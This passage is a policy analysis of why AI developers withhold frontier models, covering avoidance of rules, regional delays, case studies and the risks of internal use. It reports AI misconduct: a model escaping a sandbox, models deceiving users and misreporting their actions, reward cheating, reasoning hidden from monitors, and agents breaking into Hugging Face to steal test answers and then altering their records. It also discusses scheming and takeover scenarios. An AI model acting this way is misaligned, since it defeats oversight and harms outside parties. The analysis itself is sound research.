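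P and S also depend on what other companies sell. If a competitor already offers an equally good model, release gives rivals almost nothing new, so S is close to zero, and withholding mostly sends customers elsewhere. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described the industry to Axios as one of "constant leapfrogging". In such a market, few developers stay far enough ahead for exclusive use to be worth much.

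Finally, a company can only guess at S, because it depends on how much a rival would gain from a model, how soon, and what the lost lead would be worth years later. Two executives could honestly estimate S for the same model at $1 billion and $5.5 billion. In the example, only the executive with the higher estimate would withhold the model because of the licence.

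## Telling avoidance from caution and other motives

A release-triggered rule has caused a developer to withhold a model only if the developer would have released it without the rule. In the earlier invented example, this means comparing what the developer chose under the licence with what it would have chosen under no rule.

A law can also delay or prevent a release without the developer trying to avoid it. A developer may need two more months to finish tests that the law requires, or may find that its model can't meet the law's standard. Customers would have had the model sooner without the law, but the developer is complying with it. Evidence of avoidance must also show that the developer could have met the law's requirements but withheld the model to escape them.

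Companies often have several motives at once. Suppose a company's security team wants to withhold a model, and its lawyers are glad to avoid the report that a release would require. If the security team would have persuaded the company anyway, the company isn't withholding the model to avoid the rule. But if the executives were evenly split and the work of writing the report decided the matter, the company is avoiding the rule, even if nobody considered the report the main reason.

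### Evidence for each motive

Nobody can rerun a company's decision without the law, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what the company does before and after.

| Reason for withholding | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a rule | Internal papers treat the duty as a reason to withhold; the developer releases the model where the rule does not apply, or soon after its repeal |
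| Caution about misuse | People who can repair the danger get access first; general release follows once safeguards work |
| Failed safety tests | Bad results date from before the decision; the developer releases other models that passed, under the same laws |
| Shortage of computing power | The developer rations its other models; release follows the arrival of new chips |
| Secrecy | The developer does not disclose the model and restricts access even among its staff |
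| Publicity | The developer makes striking claims about a model that few people can check or buy |
| Government pressure | An official makes a request or order, and the developer then changes its plan |

Some of this evidence fits more than one motive. A company that fears misuse, lacks chips or wants publicity might first offer a model to a few large customers. What happens to the model later is usually better evidence of motive than the launch.

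Government pressure is the easiest motive to identify, because the request comes from outside the company. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, and that companies were increasingly confused about the government's wish to review models before release. OpenAI would probably have released the model more widely without the request, but it was doing what the government wanted, so this was not avoidance.

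### What delays in Europe show

The most systematic evidence comes from comparing regions. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

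These percentages come to about 41 and 26 releases. Together that is close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed, so a model that was late in both places probably counts as two cases. The researchers tentatively judged regulation to be the primary cause, though not always the only one, in 56 of the 68. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as too little computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

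Data protection law was the main barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attribute the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models.

Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. One of these decisions is close to a natural experiment. *Meta announces withholding its latest AI model from the EU* (Luo) reports that Meta planned to release a Llama model that could process images and audio, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta still planned to launch the model in the UK and a text-only model in the EU. The model was the same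 and the EU and UK laws were similar, so the main difference was probably how the authorities applied them, and Meta would probably have released the model in the EU under a more predictable regime. This is good evidence that regulation can keep a model out of one region, but the regulation concerned personal data and Meta still planned to release the model elsewhere.

Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model. In the UK, no model was delayed while it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU had one such delay, of 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model as soon as American ones could. Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place, though they restricted a few others, including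 Mythos, to selected users. GovAI's researchers suggest that delays became rarer because the companies had gained experienced compliance staff and stronger reasons to sell widely, and because regulators had made the rules clearer.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, had linked an OpenAI delay to the Act, an Apple delay to the EU's Digital Markets Act, and a Meta delay to data protection law. But the firm was discussing which laws people had cited, and in November 2024 the Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another nine months. OpenAI could have been preparing for them early, but the firm's account is weak evidence compared with a review of 375 releases.

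More basically, the study cannot detect a model that a company withholds everywhere, because it measures delay against the American release. Such a model has no release date in any country and is not among the 375. The method would also miss most effects of California's law. If the state's transparency report held up a launch by a month and the company then launched worldwide on the same day, the study would record no delay. It would also record none if a company held back its American launch until its European paperwork was ready.

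The public sources may also overstate the role of regulation. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches. Some of these companies want Europe to relax those rules, so they have an incentive to blame the law for a delay when the product wasn't ready.

The data also end in May 2026. By then, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. The absence of delays in early 2026 is still mildly reassuring, because the duties were already law. Fines might change companies' behaviour, but a developer that dislikes a duty can also release the model without complying. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, examined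 the training-data summaries that the Act requires. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL concedes that Sol may not need its own summary if OpenAI built it on Luna. Even so, 20 missing summaries for released models suggest that this duty had not kept many models off the market.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos was the model's skill at hacking. The company reported that Mythos had found flaws in every operating system and browser it tested (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). When testers asked the model to try to escape a sandbox, it succeeded and emailed one of its developers to say so.

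However, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Logan Graham, the company never formally planned to make this version generally available. This weakens the case that Anthropic was avoiding regulation, because a rule cannot have stopped a release nobody had planned. It also makes Anthropic seem to have given up less by withholding the model than the headlines implied. The company always meant to sell something similar. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes a plan to let selected companies test Mythos before similar models reached the public.

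Anthropic's next steps were consistent with caution about misuse. It first shared Mythos with organisations that could repair flaws, then sold the filtered Fable 5 to the public. Both steps probably triggered some legal duties, which makes avoiding such duties an unlikely motive.

Government pressure doesn't explain the original decision, which Forrest dates to mid-April and Axios to 7 April. The export controls and the executive order on reviewing models both came later, in June. Secrecy is also a poor explanation after the announcement, since Anthropic published a detailed system card, though the company had kept quiet until a leak in late March.

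Publicity and a shortage of chips are harder to rule out as motives, though neither has anything to do with escaping a legal duty. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic could have been sincere and still enjoyed the attention. It was short of computing power later in the year, and a small group of partners would have been easier to serve than the public.

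### Google's two-week restriction on Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google wanted to prevent misuse by hackers and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

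There was reason to suspect other motives. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model's performance lacking. Google called the report inaccurate. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also said in May that the next major model would arrive in June, but the model that observers expected never came out. Poor morale at Google DeepMind reportedly contributed to the delay.

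The restriction lasted 13 days. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 13 October that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model. Doubts about quality might explain why Google was months late, but they explain the restriction less well, because the company was already promoting the model with benchmark results. Caution and the voluntary federal review are both better explanations, but they are hard to separate because a company might use the review period to finish its own checks.

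Google gained almost nothing legally from the restriction. Under California's law, Argon probably counted as deployed as soon as outside experts began using it for their own security work. The restriction could have delayed the duties that depend on wider release by 13 days at most.

Google's staff had been using Argon for weeks before its launch. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. Outsiders can't tell from such internal use whether a company is testing a product, catching up on safeguards or postponing a legal duty. Google's quick general release of Argon makes the last explanation unlikely.

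### The failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

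This case is better documented than Mythos because OpenAI had set a launch date and named the tests that changed its mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September with businesses, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. California's law and the Commission's power to impose fines were already in force on that date. Since OpenAI released one model and cancelled another within a month under the same laws, the difference in test results is a much better explanation for the cancellation than avoiding regulation.

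The law may still have contributed in a way unrelated to avoidance. If the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was part of the safety framework California requires OpenAI to follow, releasing the model might have broken the law. The legal duty would then have made the company's own promise harder to abandon, as the legislature intended.

### Model 2

Anthropic's Model 2 is the strongest evidence against the view that companies withhold models only out of caution. When Anthropic disclosed the model in August 2026, it told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates but does not intend to release. It did not cite dangerous abilities or a failed test. Yet staff used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A developer that wanted the benefits of a strong model without the duties of release would behave in much the same way.

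Other explanations are more plausible than avoidance. Model 2 improved on Mythos by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, so Anthropic may have expected too little extra revenue to justify another launch. An analyst who posts as ChrisGPT suggested to Axios that if Anthropic kept developing AI internally while its rivals slowed down, it would probably be the first to build human-level general AI. That would be a reason to keep a research tool private even without a law. Anthropic would also have gained little by avoiding the rules, because it had already discussed Model 2's risks in a public report. But no outsider can be sure, since the company's explanation is brief and its internal discussion is private.

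### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026 is the fullest account of what employees think, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The debate is about whether to train new models at all, as well as whether to keep them internal. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop.

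The reasons Mills reports concern safety and control. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to trick them, which would make many current methods fail.

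Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They were therefore worried about pressure to release the models, which does not fit well with the idea that legal duties were leading the companies to withhold them. However, researchers know about test results, while lawyers and senior executives would know whether a legal duty had affected a decision, and Mills does not describe the anonymous sources' jobs in enough detail to show whether any of them were in a position to know this.

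The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and other fields. Depending on how a company designed those products, some duties triggered by release might not apply to the underlying model, even if the company acted entirely out of caution.

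### Has any developer admitted to avoidance?

No developer is publicly known to have said that it withheld a model to avoid AI safety rules. Meta's statement about Llama comes closest, but it applied to only one region and was mostly about data protection.

This silence is only modest evidence that avoidance has not happened. A company has little reason to announce such a motive, and its lawyers' advice is normally confidential. Outsiders who don't know that a model exists also can't ask why it hasn't been released. But companies readily blame regulation when they leave Europe out of a launch, because complaining helps them lobby for lighter rules. A developer that withheld a finished product because of California's law would have a similar reason to say so, and no developer has said this.

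Avoidance has also had little time to appear. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for four months. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. These laws mostly require disclosure, so how companies behave under them is poor evidence of how they would respond to a licensing requirement.

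## How risk changes when a model stays inside

Every frontier model spends weeks or months inside its company before anyone outside can use it. That period carries risk even if the company releases the model on time, so it can't count against withholding. A fair comparison starts on the day the company would otherwise have released the model, and compares the risk when only staff have it with the risk when customers have it too.

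Staff use the model whether or not the company releases it, so the risk that an employee misuses it is the same either way. Withholding the model increases any danger that depends on outsiders not having it, or that the company would have reduced while preparing it for sale.

### Misuse and copying

Withholding a model lowers the risk of misuse by the public. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can't get it from a model they can't use, whereas the filters on a public model can fail, as Amazon found with Fable 5. How much withholding helps depends on what happens before release. If software makers use the time to repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, some attacks never become possible. If nothing changes, withholding only delays the risk. If a competitor releases an equally capable model after two months, withholding prevents very little misuse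 after that.

Withholding a model also keeps rivals from using it in their own work. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how careful the rivals are and what the company does with its lead. It could use a three-month lead to run more safety tests or to start training its next model sooner.

### Dangers inside the company

A company that doesn't plan to release a model has no launch deadline for finishing its safeguards. In 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran their internal systems with incomplete guardrails, but some has appeared since. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan did not tie this to a particular case, but Anthropic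 had said in July that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies during tests.

Releasing a model would not necessarily fix the problem of weaker internal safeguards, because staff can keep using a less filtered version after the model goes on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts this as internal use too. The weaker safeguards can therefore be present whether the developer withholds the model or releases it.

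Internal models also have more access than released ones. A customer's coding agent works on the customer's files, while an internal agent may help train or evaluate the next model, which Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks. A fault in such an agent can pass into the next model, or into the tests that should catch the fault. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals of their own. A company might unknowingly let such a system do its research, or even use it in place of human safety researchers, and the system could use that work to gather resources unnoticed.

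The company would probably give its agents the same permissions after a release, so withholding makes this danger worse only if outsiders would have found the fault sooner. That is plausible, because millions of customers try a model on far more kinds of tasks than a few thousand employees do.

A company can use a model to automate AI research whether or not it sells the model, so the effect of withholding on that research is easy to overstate. Withholding may free some chips, but it widens the company's lead mainly by preventing rivals from using the model in their own research.

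Insiders can do more harm with a model that nobody else has. If an employee used it to attack a bank, for example, the bank would have weaker tools to defend itself. Keeping a model in-house may give thieves fewer opportunities, because a company that sells a model has to run copies of it on more servers, perhaps in other firms' data centres. But a thief who succeeded would have a model that no one can buy.

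Concentration of power is the risk that depends most directly on withholding. Stix and colleagues describe a company that privately uses its AI systems to rapidly improve their successors, and gains enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside can react. Selling the best model would spread only part of that advantage. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), very loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

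| Risk | Likely effect of withholding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Falls, at least until release | Outsiders cannot use the model |
| Copying by rivals | Falls | Rivals cannot train on its answers or build with it |
| Weak safeguards | Rises somewhat | No launch date by which to finish them |
| Faulty agents with access to code and chips | Same or higher | Same permissions, but fewer people to find the faults |
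| Automated AI research | Developer slightly faster, rivals slower | Chips stay in research, and only one company has the tool |
| Misuse by insiders | More harmful | Defenders outside have weaker models |
| Theft | Less likely but more harmful | Fewer copies, each worth more to a thief |
| Concentration of power | Rises | One company alone has the capability |

### From six weeks to seven and a half months

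Suppose a company would normally use a model internally for about a month and a half before releasing it, but decides to keep it inside for seven and a half months. Suppose also that each month in which only the company has the model brings a 0.2% chance of a serious accident that release would have prevented. This figure is invented, and it excludes accidents that are just as likely after release.

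The chance of an accident is then about 0.3% over the normal phase and 1.5% over the longer one, a fivefold rise. Withholding adds six months to the phase and 1.2 percentage points to the chance of an accident. Any other small monthly chance would give the same ratio. A large monthly chance would give a smaller ratio, because an accident would be likely to happen early anyway. At 10% a month, the total chance would go from about 15% to about 55%, less than a fourfold rise.

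The bigger assumption is that monthly risk stays constant. It could fall as staff learn more about the model and fix the faults they find. If risk fell by 20% each month, the longer phase would carry a little under three times the risk of the shorter one. Risk could also rise, because staff who have worked with a model for months without trouble may give it more permissions and check its work less. The model may also help build better tools that widen the company's lead, and people who want to steal it may learn that it exists. If risk rose by 20% each month, the longer phase would carry about nine times the risk of the shorter one.

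The calculation also follows a single model, while a company usually has several. If a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one after six weeks, staff are using an unreleased model about half the time. If it keeps each model for seven and a half months, they always have at least one unreleased model, and two and a half on average. The total time models spend inside rises fivefold, but the share of the year with any unreleased model only doubles. If staff stop using an old model as soon as a better one arrives, doubling is probably the better estimate, though the newest model will also be further ahead of anything the public has.

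### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known accident with an unreleased model happened during a test. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then found that the agents responsible were running on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

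OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into other outside accounts, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Gioino reports that Sam Manning, a colleague of Chan's at GovAI, told reporters the agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering the records of their reasoning.

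So an internal model can harm people who never chose to use it, and its developer can miss the signs for weeks. This is strong evidence against the assumption that risk begins only when customers get access, but much weaker evidence about the effects of withholding. OpenAI would want to run such tests on a model it planned to sell, and the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release and that it deactivated and encrypted after the breach. Keeping models internal for longer would make such accidents more frequent only if it led to more tests of this kind or to laxer ones.

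Withholding a model could make attacks more damaging. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the breach the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face's staff caught the intruders and reconstructed the attack with open-source models, while the intruders were running partly on a model that no outsider could use. The defenders coped this time, but their task would presumably get harder as the gap between internal and public models grew.

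### METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of automated AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published the assessment after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

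The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so models that Anthropic never released could count too. It then compared growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

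That interval understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

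Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and they guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

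Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Models get better because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If the two had contributed equally, and computation kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods also takes chips for experiments, so Cotra assumes that

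progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

With the same chips, making methods progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but it only weakly supports the model because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

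The main reason to expect monthly risk to rise during a long internal phase is that better models may speed up the work of building still better ones. The seventh month inside could then bring much more change than the first. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The risk may still start low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

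### How large the internal-public gap was

METR's assessment does not isolate the effect of withholding, because Anthropic's staff can also do research with released models. That effect is closer to the internal-public gap, which is how much better the best model available to staff is than the best one available to the public.

In the November 2026 online essay *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated this gap from a chart in METR's assessment. Brinton compared the best internal and public models on each day from late February, when staff got the early version of Mythos, to late September. The average gap was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was off the market.

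Converting a gap in AECI points into months requires knowing how fast AECI was rising. The published growth rate of Epoch's own index is not a safe substitute, because AECI is a separate version and its points may not be the same size. At hypothetical rates of 10 and 20 points a year, a 5-point gap would represent six and three months of progress, respectively. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the same gap now represents about half as much time as it used to.

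Only part of the gap comes from unusual withholding. At 20 points a year, a company that released every model after a routine six weeks would still have internal models about 2.5 points ahead of its public ones. The gap would grow if research sped up, even if the company held models back no longer than before. Brinton's figure is therefore an upper limit on what withholding added at Anthropic in those months, at least as far as benchmarks can measure it.

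### The argument against delaying release

In the summer of 2026, AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. It argues on safety grounds that a company should not postpone release unless it also slows development and internal use. The author holds this view tentatively and is mainly concerned with two disasters, a takeover by a misaligned AI and a seizure of power by a few people who control an AI.

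Testing a model before release may come too late to prevent it from taking over. Suppose a model that automates research inside a company builds a more capable successor, which the company tests and then releases. If the successor is able to take over, it would probably do so after release, but the decisive mistake may have happened months before the test, when the first model shaped the successor's goals. The successor may be able to appear safe, it may influence the people who decide on its release, and its usefulness would make them want to release it anyway. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 builds the misaligned Agent-5 in late 2027. Company and government leaders soon defer to Agent-5, years before one of its descendants kills anyone.

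The author adds that delay keeps the rest of the world ignorant and badly equipped, because outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and work with, and governments see less of what is coming. The author thinks that limiting access to partners, as in Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefit of release. Mowshowitz offers some support for the point about ignorance. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models rule that out.

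Misuse is the most obvious objection, and the author concedes that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably lower the risk in the short run. The author finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because gradual releases teach people about the dangers and give more defenders good tools. The balance may also differ by field. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but a company can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders.

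A company could even deliberately use the gap as protection by giving trusted defenders its best model and never selling anything that advanced the public frontier. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this might be the best policy against misuse in the near term. The policy would cost the company a lot of revenue, though, and if the company ever abandoned it, the public would receive several steps of progress at once.

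The author thinks the biggest downside of releasing a model is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner, and the leading company would have a smaller lead to use for safety work. The author still thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh this, and suggests that companies might block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to try. The claim that the benefits outweigh the downside is a guess, and the whole recommendation depends on it. If rivals gained six months from each release while outside safety researchers learned little, the recommendation would be wrong even by the author's own reasoning.

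The author also accepts that a delayed release might lead a company to slow its internal work. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The export controls of June restricted some of Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI had paused training twice by late September after its agents escaped, according to Gioino. But Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily while the company had no plan to release it. In these cases, internal work slowed because of a government order or an accident, not because of a decision not to sell.

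The essay lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures that could widen the gap. This part of the argument is less convincing, because SB 53's transparency report adds too little work to delay most releases by much. The argument applies better to licences, open-ended government orders and a company's own decision to hold a model for many months.

### Which assumptions decide the net effect

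Keeping a model inside the company for another month lowers total risk if it prevents more harm outside than it adds. If the added risk is 0.2% a month, the invented figure from the earlier example, withholding would have to reduce the risk of equally serious harm from misuse and rivals' research by more than 0.2 percentage points a month. Nobody has measured either risk well.

The risk depends mostly on how the company uses the model. If it locks the model away, as OpenAI did with the prototype after the breach, there is almost no added risk inside the company, and withholding is very likely an improvement. If thousands of agents keep running on the model with access to training code, the added risk could be considerable. Readers can therefore learn little about the risk from a report that a company has "held back" a model for safety, unless it also describes how staff use the model.

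How long it makes sense to withhold a model also depends on the type of danger. Mythos could find flaws that software makers could then repair, so the first months of restricted access gave real protection. Each further month added less, because the most important repairs came first and other companies were building similar models. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, there would be no quick repair to wait for, so a company might reasonably keep it from the public for as long as its filters remained unreliable.

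The hardest case is a model that is exceptionally good at AI research but no better than public models at hacking or biology. Withholding it would prevent hardly any misuse and would mainly slow competitors. That makes the world safer only if competitors are more reckless than the leader, or if the leader uses the time for safety work. If AI research is compounding in the way Cotra fears, the leader's advantage would also grow each month, and a mistake in its models would have longer to spread before outsiders could find it. To justify secrecy in this case, a company would need to show that it was slowing its own research as well.

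## What outsiders can see of an unreleased model

Few outsiders can check a company's claim that it is handling a withheld model carefully or has slowed its own research. Customers can test a released model, and partners can test one the developer shares with them. If only staff have the model, outsiders depend on what the company and its employees tell them, and on noticing any harm the model does outside the company.

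### Comparing the sources of information

| Source | Released model | Partner-only model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Anyone with access | Partners, on the developer's terms | Evaluators the developer invites |
| User reports | The public and paying customers | Dozens or hundreds of organisations | Staff, who report to the company |
| System card | California requires the main contents | The same, unless partners mainly evaluate the model | Voluntary |
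| Confidential summaries | Officials learn about risks from staff use | The same | The same |
| Incident reports | Required, and customers may notice the incident first | Required, and partners may notice first | Required, but outsiders notice only if harm reaches them |
| Whistleblowers | Outsiders can test some claims on the model | Partners can test some claims | Outsiders cannot test the claims |
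| Leaks | Add details | May reveal the model before its announcement | May be the first sign that the model exists |

Release guarantees that people the developer didn't choose will eventually examine the model, but not that outsiders will test it early enough. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is sound.

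Outsiders can find things a model's developer missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Hugging Face encountered OpenAI's unreleased prototype only when agents running on it broke in.

The summaries that large developers send to California give officials a regular account of internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what the company writes. The summaries can also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company can call each change too small to disclose. Incident reports record failures but not the ordinary use that led to them.

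A whistleblower could fill some of these gaps. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to send whoever reports one monthly updates on any investigation. But the state's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs hundreds of research agents and knows what permissions they have may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

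The public has learned more from leaks. One revealed Mythos before Anthropic announced it, and insiders later told Axios about the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers had neither the models nor the test results, so they could not judge whether the insiders' worries were justified.

### The circular information problem

A regulator normally establishes first that a law covers a company's activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal models. To establish that the law applies, the regulator may need to know how much computation the company used to train the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. But it cannot compel the company to provide these facts until it has established that the law applies.

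Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Senate's proposed Risk Evaluation Act, because the Department of Energy could request a system's code and data only if it knew which developers to ask. They think a company could break the law for years by running a powerful system internally without joining the testing programme. The department might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the system.

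The problem is less severe for famous companies. Regulators already know that OpenAI trains frontier models, but they may not know that a particular unreleased model exists, so they could ask the company about the wrong thing. They may not even have heard of a little-known laboratory with private funding and no products.

New York's law requires a large developer to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. The department will therefore have a list of companies but not of their internal models. California has no such register. The EU's duty to notify the Commission would identify individual models, but a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe can argue that the duty does not apply.

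Congress can also subpoena a company as part of an inquiry without first showing that an AI law covers it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about automated AI research. Mowshowitz was responding to findings that Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, so the proposal targets a company that had already disclosed a lot. A more secretive rival would have given Congress less reason to ask. If subpoenas mainly followed voluntary disclosure, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

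### What a report on internal use should contain

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a standard for reports on internal use. The standard is meant to let companies use one format for California's law, New York's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for companies' safety teams, but also for regulators and auditors who need to recognise a good report.

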